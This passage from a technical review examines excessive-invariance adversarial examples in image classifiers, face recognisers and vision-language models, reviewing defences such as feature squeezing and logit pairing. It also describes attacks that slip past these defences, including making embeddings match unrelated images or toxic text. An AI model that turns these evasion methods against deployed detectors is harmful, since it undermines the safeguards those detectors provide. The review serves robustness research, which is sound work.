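3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards to get a new picture, F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B).

The new picture is certain to have exactly A's scores, but it could look like A, B or neither. On MNIST and ImageNet it looked like B, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. A picture of one object could therefore have the same scores as a picture of another for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

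Jacobsen and colleagues also held z_s fixed and moved z_n in equal steps from one image's value to another's. The picture gradually became a different digit while all ten scores stayed constant.

The invertible network classifies ImageNet images about as accurately as some standard networks. Its error rate was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. To check that invertibility wasn't the reason it ignored visible changes, Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. They altered one image with 3,000 steps of gradient descent to reduce the mean squared difference between its 1,000 scores and those of a second image, with no limit on the size of the change. In the examples they show, the altered image keeps its own appearance but has approximately the second image's scores. They give no success rate.

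A picture that looks like B but has A's scores may also be a small-perturbation example made from B. This is especially plausible for the ResNet-152 version, where the search starts from B. A further test on MNIST avoids this problem by using only ordinary digits. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on z_n alone, the part that the original classifier doesn't use. It misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the original, a difference of about five digits in 10,000. The unused part therefore identified the digit as well as the decision part did.

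More training data wouldn't necessarily have helped. On a version of the two-spheres task with radii of 1 and 10, an invertible network trained on 500,000 points classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. Yet its answer stayed the same as a point moved from the inner sphere to the outer one. A classifier trained on the part of the code that the network didn't use to classify points did not make this mistake in the same region.

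### Why training can stop early

The explanation uses mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures in bits how much z reveals about the label y. Because z_s and z_n together preserve the whole image,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term measures only the information about the label that the remainder, z_n, adds once z_s is known. Training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, increases the first term on the right. With ten equally common digits, the label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Once z_s supplies all 3.3 bits on the training data, the last term is zero and using z_n can't reduce the loss further, even if z_n alone would also supply 3.3 bits. Cross-entropy therefore trains a network to use enough features to predict the label, but not every feature relevant to it.

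Jacobsen and colleagues tested this by adding an easy feature to MNIST. In one version, each training image had an extra pixel whose position indicated the digit's class, and the test images didn't have this pixel. In a second version, each class had its own type of background texture during training, and the test images paired textures with digits at random.

| Planted feature | Network | Training error | Error once the feature was missing or random |
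|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | ResNet | 0% | 73.8% |
| One pixel | Invertible network | 0% | 57.1% |
| Texture | ResNet | 0% | 87.8% |
| Texture | Invertible network | 0.2% | 73.7% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 90%. The digit's shape is enough for almost perfect accuracy on ordinary MNIST, but here it had become close to a missing feature, as Tang and colleagues use the term.

The information argument explains why a network can stop learning with some features unused, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes a reason this tends to happen. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on each training example shrinks as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. If the network quickly learns one feature that classifies most examples correctly, those examples soon contribute almost no gradient, and too little remains for the network to learn a second feature.

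The effect can be abrupt, as a demonstration with points in a plane shows. When neither coordinate alone separated the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both. After a slight shift of the data opened a narrow gap, the horizontal coordinate was enough to separate the classes, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common methods of preventing overfitting made no difference. A penalty on large output scores restored the curved boundary, which supports the proposed mechanism.

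*Gradient Starvation* also proves that strengthening a dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to a second, linked feature. The proof covers a simplified case with two classes, only these two features, and a network so wide that its output depends linearly on its parameters. The paper names excessive invariance as a consequence, but adds that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant one stays reliable.

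### Networks trained without labels

Cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained without labels have a similar weakness. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. They call the result a model metamer, after physically different colours that look identical to the human eye. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

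People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten vision networks but did little better than chance on those from the last stages. The networks still classified all of these metamers the same way as the original images. People also often failed to recognise metamers from networks trained without labels and from two networks that recognise spoken words.

Late-stage metamers mostly look like noise, so they show that networks discard much of what people need to recognise an object. They don't show that a network confuses two recognisable objects. Feather and colleagues also found that how well other networks recognised a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did. They conclude that each network has its own invariances beyond those its task requires. This fits the transfer tests by He and colleagues, in which most altered images lost their original label on a different classifier.

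Some insensitivity is useful. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures that differ as much as possible from a reference image but preserve the response of one class unit, such as the "cup" output of a ResNet-50. Like Tang and colleagues, they searched the latent space of a generative model, but without using gradients. When they measured difference in pixels, the search mainly changed brightness and contrast. When they measured it in the network's middle layers, the search changed texture, and in the late layers it changed pose. A network that recognises cups should ignore most of these changes. The responses were only roughly constant, though, and fell by 34% on average in a test on 77 class units.

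### From digits to faces

None of these experiments used a face recogniser, so applying the explanation to FaceNet is an inference. FaceNet is also trained with a triplet loss instead of cross-entropy, but the triplet loss can stop driving learning early in the same way. Once a stranger's photograph is further from the anchor than the matching photograph by the required margin, the triplet adds nothing to the loss, whichever features created the gap.

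Few people in a collection of real photographs appear with more than one apparent gender, so the training data contains hardly any pairs in which only the apparent gender of a face changes. Training therefore leaves open how the network should score such pairs. Gender helps to separate strangers, but it isn't essential. Telling 8 million people apart takes about 23 bits of information, and a two-way gender label supplies at most one. Features fine enough to distinguish a man from millions of other men will usually distinguish him from women as well. A network trained this way would probably use gender a little, which is roughly what NIST's false match rates for strangers suggest.

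Training on identity labels may even make the network give less weight to some signs of gender. Photographs of a woman with and without make-up have the same label, as do those of a man with and without a beard. Ignoring these differences improves recognition, but people rely on them to judge whether a face is male or female.

Researchers could test this explanation by training two recognisers on the same photographs and giving one of them extra gender-altered faces, labelled as new people. If missing examples are the cause, only that recogniser should learn to reject such faces. This training is not a recommended fix, because the recogniser might also learn to reject people who have transitioned.

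### From a goose to a terrier

The exact recombination method works only on invertible networks, but Level Set Traversal, by Balasubramanian and colleagues, needs only a network's gradients. It turned a photograph of a goose (the source image) into a Scottish terrier (the target) by stepping perpendicular to the gradient and correcting for lost confidence. With the settings used for ImageNet, each step covers 1% of the way along the perpendicular direction, and each correction changes no pixel value by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm stops after 400 steps, or earlier if confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. The network, a standard ResNet-50, labelled every picture on the path "goose" with very high confidence.

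Balasubramanian and colleagues then ran the algorithm on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five random targets for each. They tested standard and adversarially trained versions of two models, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called DeiT-S. The adversarially trained versions had learned from images with small perturbations. In the table, path confidence is the average confidence in the source class along the straight line from the source image to the finished one. Triangle confidence is the same average over all mixtures of the source and two finished images. The last two columns compare the finished image with the target.

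| Network | Confidence on source | Path confidence | Triangle confidence | Root-mean-square difference from target | Largest difference in any pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 | 0.746 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 | 0.116 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 | 0.821 |

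The high path confidence suggests that the region a network confidently classifies as "goose" is shaped like a star, meaning that a straight line from its centre to any other point in the region stays inside. The goose photograph is the centre, and one arm reaches towards the terrier, another towards a meerkat, and so on. Balasubramanian and colleagues think there may be as many arms as there are images of other classes, which would make it impractical to remove them one at a time. They tested only a sample of directions, so their estimate is an extrapolation.

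Images near the end of each arm are stronger evidence of a mistake than images in the middle. An image halfway along the line blends a goose and a terrier, so "goose" is a defensible label for it. The clear errors are the images near the terrier that the network still labels "goose".

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks more invariant. Their ResNet-50 results support this, since triangle confidence rises from 0.56 to 0.83 even though confidence on the source images falls. Their DeiT-S results don't, because both path and triangle confidence fall. Adversarial training also makes the target harder to reach, and traces of the source image are sometimes visible in the finished picture.

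### The same picture as a small perturbation

The terrier picture that the network classifies as a goose is also a small-perturbation example when compared with the real photograph of the terrier. For the standard ResNet-50, finished pictures differ from their target photographs by a root-mean-square of 0.008, or about two brightness levels out of 255. The largest change to any pixel value is typically no more than about twelve levels.

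The algorithm also comes close to fading one photograph into the other, and the projection away from the gradient hardly bends the path. If each step covered exactly 1% of the remaining distance in a straight line, 100 steps would leave about 37% of that distance. Balasubramanian and colleagues report an average distance of 0.141 after 100 steps, so a straight line would give 0.052 after 200 steps, 0.019 after 300 and 0.007 after 400. They measured 0.052, 0.019 and 0.008.

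The corrections along the gradient matter much more. Without them, the finished images were on average 0.093 from their targets instead of 0.008, presumably because many runs stopped when confidence fell. So moving across the gradient was usually not enough to reach an image of a terrier that the network classified as a goose. The algorithm also had to add a faint pattern of the kind used in small-perturbation attacks.

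Even so, a continuous region of high confidence connects the pictures that Level Set Traversal finds to their source images. Ordinary small-perturbation attacks find isolated pockets of high confidence instead. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of images, adding faint noise to one image until the network gave it the other's label. They then measured confidence in that label along the straight line between the altered image and the other one. The median fell almost to zero in the middle.

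For adversarially trained networks, the changes are harder to describe as small perturbations, because some pixel values change by three quarters of the full range or more. Tausani and colleagues found that these networks, too, are not necessarily sensitive to the same changes as people. When the search altered an adversarially trained network's deep layers instead of the pixels, people and other networks were much worse at recognising the resulting images.

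### Matching embeddings in vision transformers

Class scores are some way from what a face recogniser produces, which is an embedding. Salman, Bin Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, tried to make the embeddings of unrelated images coincide. Their main model, ImageBind, gives each image an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Starting from one image, they adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

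½ ‖f(x) − f(target)‖²

where f is the embedding. Pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry all ended up with almost the same embedding as a photograph of a boy holding a tench, a kind of fish. The method also worked on several other vision transformers, including BEiT, DeiT and Swin.

These matches are weak evidence of what the models ignore. The unaltered pictures had very different embeddings, so the models distinguished a church from a boy with a fish. The search made the embeddings match by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. It moved in directions to which the models are over-sensitive, where the embedding changes about a hundred times faster than in a random direction.

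Salman and colleagues also found evidence of invariance. Their network maps 150,528 input numbers to 1,024 outputs, so very small steps in at least 149,504 independent directions leave the embedding unchanged. They sampled 10,000 of these directions at random and confirmed that the embedding barely moved. But a random direction in pixel space looks like noise, and the test doesn't show that any of these directions would turn a church into a fish.

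In a second study, *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Bin Shams and Liu (2024) matched images to text. ImageBind embeds images and text in the same space, so an image's embedding can match a sentence's. They matched an image to each of 992 short toxic comments using changes too small to see. The altered images were much more sensitive to added random noise than the originals, and they suggest using this difference to detect them.

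### Vision-language models

Models that answer written questions about pictures can have a related problem. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that a question asked about and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word moved. Across six open models and three sets of questions, the probabilities barely moved in 40% to 97% of cases. In a test on one model, blurring the whole picture left them nearly unchanged in only 6% of cases.

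To find out where the change was lost, Zhang examined 83 cases in which one of the models was insensitive. A simple classifier that used only the output of each model's vision component could tell the blurred pictures from the clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the model's most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of the cases. The vision component's output contained information about the change, but the language component mostly did not use it. Similarly, the invertible network's unused numbers were enough to identify the digit.

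The comparison is limited because detecting blur is easier than extracting the answer to a question. An unchanged answer can also be correct, for instance when a blurred dog is still recognisable. When one model was asked which objects were present, it made errors in 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of cases and in none of the most sensitive fifth. On a test of basic visual distinctions the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

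Models can also be insensitive to changes in text. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) kept the image the same and changed an object, colour or number in its caption. Some models, mainly from the SigLIP family, could score the false caption above the human-written one.

Image-caption training data may be part of the cause. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) gives the example of two photographs of small birds on branches. Their captions have a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum, but a vision model gives the photographs a similarity of −0.06. Training a model only to match pictures with such captions does little to make it preserve what distinguishes the two photographs.

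Gideoni and colleagues also left a concept out of the paired images and text used to join a vision model to a language model. The combined system failed to recognise the concept, even though each model had already learned it. This result is the closest parallel here to the proposed explanation for faces, which is that a recogniser has information about gender but its training pairs never require it to treat a change of gender as a change of person.

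## Do defences against pixel perturbations help?

Most defences against adversarial examples are designed to keep a network's answer the same when an image changes slightly. In a Type I attack, the answer stays the same when it should change, so there is little reason to expect these defences to work. Tang and colleagues tried two of them, a detector that flags suspicious images and retraining on adversarial examples.

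### Flagging suspicious images

The detector was feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). It runs the network on an image and again on a simplified copy. The simplification either reduces the number of brightness or colour levels or smooths each pixel with its neighbours. People can still see what the picture shows, but the delicate pattern behind a small-perturbation attack tends to break up. If F(x) is the simplified copy, the detector rejects the image x when

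D(f1(x), f1(F(x))) ≥ ζ

where D is the distance between the two outputs and ζ is a threshold. With about 5% of ordinary images flagged by mistake, Xu and colleagues detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. None of the eleven attacks they used took the detector into account.

Tang and colleagues ran the detector on 500 test digits and on adversarial examples made from them. One simplification turned every pixel black or white, and the other was a 2-by-2 median filter. The table gives the share of images that the detector flagged.

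| Images | ζ = 0.2510 | ζ = 0.6089 | ζ = 0.9353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 23.4% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| Type I examples | 30.6% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Small-perturbation examples, four attacks | 87.0% to 99.8% | 77.6% to 98.0% | 72.6% to 90.2% |

Tang and colleagues see no significant difference between the first two rows. This claim is slightly too strong at the lowest threshold, where the gap is about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets as independent. But a detector that rejects 23% of clean images to catch 31% of attacks is of little use.

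For FaceNet, the detector smoothed each picture and flagged it if the embedding moved by more than 1.2. The small-perturbation examples came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps within a norm bound. With a 5-by-5 filter, the detector flagged 97.1% of the PGD examples, 6.4% of unaltered photographs and 3.2% of the Type I faces. With a 3-by-3 filter, it flagged 48.7% of the PGD examples and none of the photographs or Type I faces. The Type I faces were probably flagged less often than real photographs because the SVAE's pictures are already blurry, so smoothing changes them less.

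The detector only compares the network's output for a picture with its output for a smoothed copy. If the network labels a 5 as a 4 because it gives no weight to the strokes that distinguish the two digits, it will usually give those strokes no weight in the smoothed copy either. Both outputs are then "4", so the detector doesn't flag the picture.

Squeezing can create the problem when a network uses it as a first step. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues consider a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a cutoff at half brightness. Small perturbations rarely push a pixel across the cutoff, so the classifier resists them well. But a visible grey stroke at 40% brightness disappears. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become the same image after this step, so no later layer can tell them apart.

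Small perturbations can also get past feature squeezing. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) shows that the combined detector fails against an attacker who adapts to it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got nearly all their examples past it just by strengthening existing attacks. The high detection rates in Tang's tables therefore apply to attackers who don't try to avoid the detector. The SVAE search wasn't set up to avoid it either, so the comparison between the two kinds of attack is fair in that respect.

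### Retraining on adversarial examples

Adversarial logit pairing retrains a network on pairs of images, each consisting of an original x and a perturbed copy x + δ. A logit is the raw score that a network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write the loss as

L(x, y) + λ D(f(x), f(x + δ))

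The first term rewards the correct label y on the original image. The second, with weight λ, penalises any difference between the scores for the two images.

The second term penalises differences between the network's scores for the original and altered images, which is sensible if both show a 3. In a Type I pair, the original is a 3 and the altered image is an 8, so the term trains the network to give them the same scores, which is the error the defence should remove. The attack has also already made the two outputs similar, so the penalty starts out small and has little effect on training.

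Tang and colleagues applied the method to LeNet, a small digit classifier, which then classified 98.5% of small-perturbation examples correctly but only 14.2% of Type I examples. They don't make clear which kind of pairs they used to train the network that scored 14.2%.

All these examples came from attacks on LeNet before it was retrained, whereas a real attacker would attack the retrained network. Engstrom and colleagues showed that a weak test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The inventors of logit pairing had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps, compared with the default of 20 in the released test code, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Retraining had slowed the attacker's search but hadn't made it fail. The inventors accepted the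 result but said that their figures came from other models, which they hadn't released. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) concluded that the method may provide some robustness, though much less than its inventors had claimed.

Tang and colleagues also retrained FaceNet in three ways. Two used logit pairing against small perturbations, one with examples from PGD and the other with examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the whole image in one step. The third used ordinary adversarial training against Type I examples, adding the altered images to the training data with corrected labels. They retrained on half the examples and tested on the other half.

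| FaceNet retrained on | Accuracy on LFW | On Type I examples | On FGSM examples | On PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I examples | 99.0% | 55.4% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| FGSM examples | 99.5% | 11.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD examples | 99.7% | 14.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Retraining on small perturbations helped little against Type I examples and may not have helped at all. Tang and colleagues don't report the original network's accuracy on the same pictures. If the test set included failed attacks, as the main experiment did, FaceNet could have rejected up to 30% of the pictures before retraining.

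The first row doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that neither kind of retraining helps against the other kind of attack. A network retrained only on Type I examples classified almost every small-perturbation example correctly, most likely because those examples were fitted so closely to the original network that almost any retraining would stop them from working. Retraining on ordinary photographs alone would have tested this. If it gave the same result, the near-perfect scores in the last two columns would be very weak evidence of robustness.

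Most of the Type I examples, by contrast, still fooled the classifier after it was retrained on FGSM or PGD examples. This is some evidence against a hidden pattern causing the classifier to report the same identity, since a faint pattern fitted to the original weights should also have stopped working, though a coarser one might not have.

Retraining on Type I examples did help, and accuracy on LFW stayed the same. But every altered face came from the same decoder, so the network may have learned to treat that decoder's blurry style as a sign of a different person. To rule this out, one could include unedited SVAE reconstructions, labelled as the same person. LFW also can't show whether the retrained network still recognises people who have transitioned.

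### Robustness that goes too far

Tramèr and colleagues make a stronger claim, that training a network to resist small perturbations can create the opposite failure. Take an image x, and let ε* be the distance to the nearest picture that people would put in another class:

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that people give x + Δ a different label

Pixel distance doesn't match human judgement, so some pictures further from x than ε*, the distance to the nearest picture of another class, still belong to x's class. For example, a digit shifted sideways can differ from the original in many pixels. Training against pixel perturbations teaches a network to keep its answer for every change smaller than a bound ε. If ε is below ε*, the training doesn't cover those more distant pictures, and the network may still get them wrong. If ε is above ε*, the training covers the nearest picture of another class, and a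 network that keeps its answer there must be wrong. The value of ε* also varies from image to image, while training normally uses one ε for all images.

An error is unavoidable only when ε is large. With a small ε, a network might classify the distant pictures correctly for some other reason. So the argument shows that robustness within a norm bound can't be enough by itself, and that too large a bound does harm. It doesn't show whether another kind of training could prevent both failures.

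To see whether this happens in practice, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits without reference to any particular network. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and then moved the original towards it within a bound. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 21 of the 100 automated alterations succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, 37 succeeded, as did 88% of the hand-made ones. A version that changed about 25 pixels by any amount succeeded on 55 digits.

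They then gave the successful pictures to several networks. The table shows how often three of these networks agreed with the new label people gave. Binary-ABS is a defended network that turns its input black and white.

| Network | Changes up to 0.3 | Changes up to 0.4 | About 25 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained, bound 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
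| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 47% |

The 0.3 column rests on about 21 pictures, of which the undefended network got roughly seven right and the defended network none. But the undefended network did better in all three columns, and in a separate series of networks, agreement with people fell as the training bound rose, even for bounds below 0.1.

The added invariance also extended further beyond the training bound than the robustness did. A network trained with a bound of 0.3 kept 92% accuracy against small-perturbation attacks of that size, but only 7% against attacks of 0.4. Networks trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended network on pictures altered by 0.3 or more.

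Their most striking case is a network with a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of the test digits, it provably keeps the correct MNIST label whatever an attacker does, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4. Yet it agreed with people on just 63% of the automated pictures at that bound and 12% of the hand-made ones. (The paper's introduction gives 60% for the automated pictures.)

Those figures follow almost directly from the guarantee. People changed their label for 37% of the automated pictures and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them on 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, but if it covers a picture that people relabelled, it guarantees that the network will keep the old label, which is now wrong.

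### Why the test scores don't reveal it

A network like this still does well on ordinary digits, because the digits in MNIST are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and the in-between pictures on which it fails don't occur among them. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the dataset also contains overly robust features, which predict the label well within the dataset and are hard to change, but which people don't use to decide. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST. A perturbation of at most 0.4 per pixel can't push a fully white pixel below one half or a black one above it, so the count hardly changes.

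They make the argument exact with an artificial task. The true label z is +1 or −1, and people read it from the sign of a feature x1, which equals z/2. Another feature, x2, is always +1 or −1 and agrees with z with probability

(1 + 1/k)/2

In the wider world, k is large. At k = 100, x2 agrees with the label 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting it. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual cases, which brings k close to 1. At k = 1.1, x2 agrees with the label 95.5% of the time.

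A network that uses only x2 is right about 95% of the time on the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing x1 by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label while the network's answer stays the same. In Tang and colleagues' terms, x1 is a missing feature and x2 is an unnecessary one that is difficult to attack. The task also includes many features that each weakly predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy uses those as well, and an attacker can change its answer by shifting all of them slightly. So the same dataset can produce either failure, depending on the training objective.

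If the errors come from features that people ignore, training could scramble those features. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting each digit at random before adding the worst perturbation within the bound. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but with large bounds they still did worse than the undefended network. This is probably because rotating or shifting a digit moves its bright pixels but barely changes how many there are, so at least one overly robust feature remains. Scrambling every such feature would require a complete list of them, which nobody has.

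### Does the same happen with photographs?

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone could train networks to resist large perturbations. For photographs, they offer an argument and a few examples from other researchers. Changing each pixel value by up to 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, some researchers have trained for robustness to changes of 32/255, which can be enough to turn one class into another. The usual bound on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 in the digit experiments. Few changes that small should alter what people see, so the unavoidable error should be rare.

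Later experiments on photographs mostly concern changes far larger than the bound used in adversarial training. When Balasubramanian and colleagues turned one photograph into another while keeping the classifier's label fixed, adversarial training made a ResNet-50 more invariant but not a small vision transformer. Tausani and colleagues searched for changes that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 does not respond to and tested other networks on the resulting images. Those that were also adversarially trained recognised the images well, even when the search had altered activations in the deep layers. Robust networks may therefore share many blind spots, and an attack on one could transfer to another more easily than the SVAE's examples did between ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

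Other evidence suggests that robustness reduces invariance. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that, for robust networks, it is hard to find two images that look different to people but get nearly the same scores for every class. Their own claim is about the final label, which can stay the same when the scores change.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied the images are that a network confidently puts in one class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave the class a probability above 90%, then repeated this many times. From the variances λ of the resulting images along their principal directions, they computed an effective number of dimensions:

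d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, d is 20. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. Across 18 networks, d was lower for the more robust ones, but even for the best it was far higher than for real photographs.

On this account, the two failures have the same cause. A class that fills nearly the whole space includes a huge number of pictures that people would reject, and it lies so close to any photograph that a small perturbation can move the photograph into it. Shrinking the class would then help with both problems. The result also extends to CLIP, which matches pictures to text by comparing embeddings, much as a face recogniser compares two faces. With a strict similarity threshold, the set of images that CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom"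 had more than 135,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528, and the set it matched to a string of gibberish had about as many.

Part of the link with robustness may come from the method, which starts from random noise that varies in every direction and changes it until the network is confident. A fragile network requires only a faint change, so the finished images are still almost as varied as the noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave the images less varied. The images are also mostly noise, which an oracle would label "garbage". A network could accept far less noise and still miss the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, so Salvatore and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the one on MNIST.

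### Making a network use the rest of the image

Jacobsen and colleagues designed a loss specifically against excessive invariance in their 2018 paper. It aims to clear information about the label out of z_n, the part of the code that their invertible network doesn't use for its class scores, z_s. The loss, called independence cross-entropy, adds another classifier, which tries to read the label from z_n:

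−log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)

Here p is the main network's probability for the correct label and q is the added classifier's. The added classifier trains to raise q, while the main network trains to raise p and lower q. The second term is about −0.01 when q is 0.99. It falls to −2.3, lowering the main network's loss, when the added classifier can only guess among ten digits and q is 0.1. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent and stabilises training.

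If z_n ends up with no information about the label, z_s provably keeps everything the image reveals about the label, even after a shortcut disappears from the data. The proof assumes that this change doesn't make z_n informative again, and that z_s can be interpreted without z_n.

On MNIST, the new loss left accuracy on ordinary digits unchanged. A separate classifier trained on z_n alone misclassified 0.34% of test digits under the old loss and 27.70% under the new one. When Jacobsen and colleagues repeated their recombination attack, changing z_n altered a digit's style but no longer turned it into another digit, at least in the examples they show.

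They conclude that they removed most of the label information from z_n, but an error rate of 27.70% doesn't support that, since guessing would give 90%. By Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty a given error rate can leave, z_n must still have contained at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits, or nearly half, so the condition in the proof wasn't met.

The tests with planted shortcuts also suggest partial success. With the same invertible network, the error fell from 57.1% to 34.7% when the telltale pixel disappeared, and from 73.7% to 60.0% when background textures were shuffled. The paper's larger headline improvement, of up to 38 points, is measured against an ordinary ResNet.

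Jacobsen and colleagues didn't try the loss on faces. In principle it would force a recogniser to use apparent gender. If each person in the training data has one apparent gender, any information about gender in z_n is also information about identity, which the loss penalises. All the gender information would then have to go into the part that the recogniser compares. But a loose match threshold could still accept a face whose gender had changed, as happened in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The method also needs an invertible network, which FaceNet isn't.

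### Training on both kinds at once

A more direct remedy is to train on small-perturbation and invariance-based examples together. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on a small digit classifier in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They produced 500 invariance-based examples with Tramèr and colleagues' program and had ten people label them. They tested the classifier on 100 PGD examples and 100 of the hand-made pictures from Tramèr's study.

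| Training | Ordinary digits | Small-perturbation examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Small-perturbation only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Small-perturbation, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training a network on small-perturbation examples and invariance-based examples one after the other undid much of the protection against small perturbations. Training on both together gave the best compromise. Rauter and colleagues calculate that joint training beats the alternatives when invariance-based examples make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks on a network.

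However, none of the methods they tried beat ordinary training on the invariance-based examples. Even when they retrained the ordinary network on those examples alone, its accuracy on them fell from 80.0% to 77.9%. Joint training seems to have repaired some of the damage from small-perturbation training without teaching the network anything new about the missing features, possibly because 500 training examples were too few. With 100 test pictures, each of these percentages is uncertain by about 8 to 10 points either way.

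The choice of labels greatly affected the results. When Rauter and colleagues labelled the altered pictures with the original digit, they in effect trained the network to ignore the change, and the ordinary network's accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9%. Ten people can quickly settle the correct label for a digit, but for a face they would have to judge whether the altered picture still shows the same person, and a network trained on their answers would learn their views of gender and identity.
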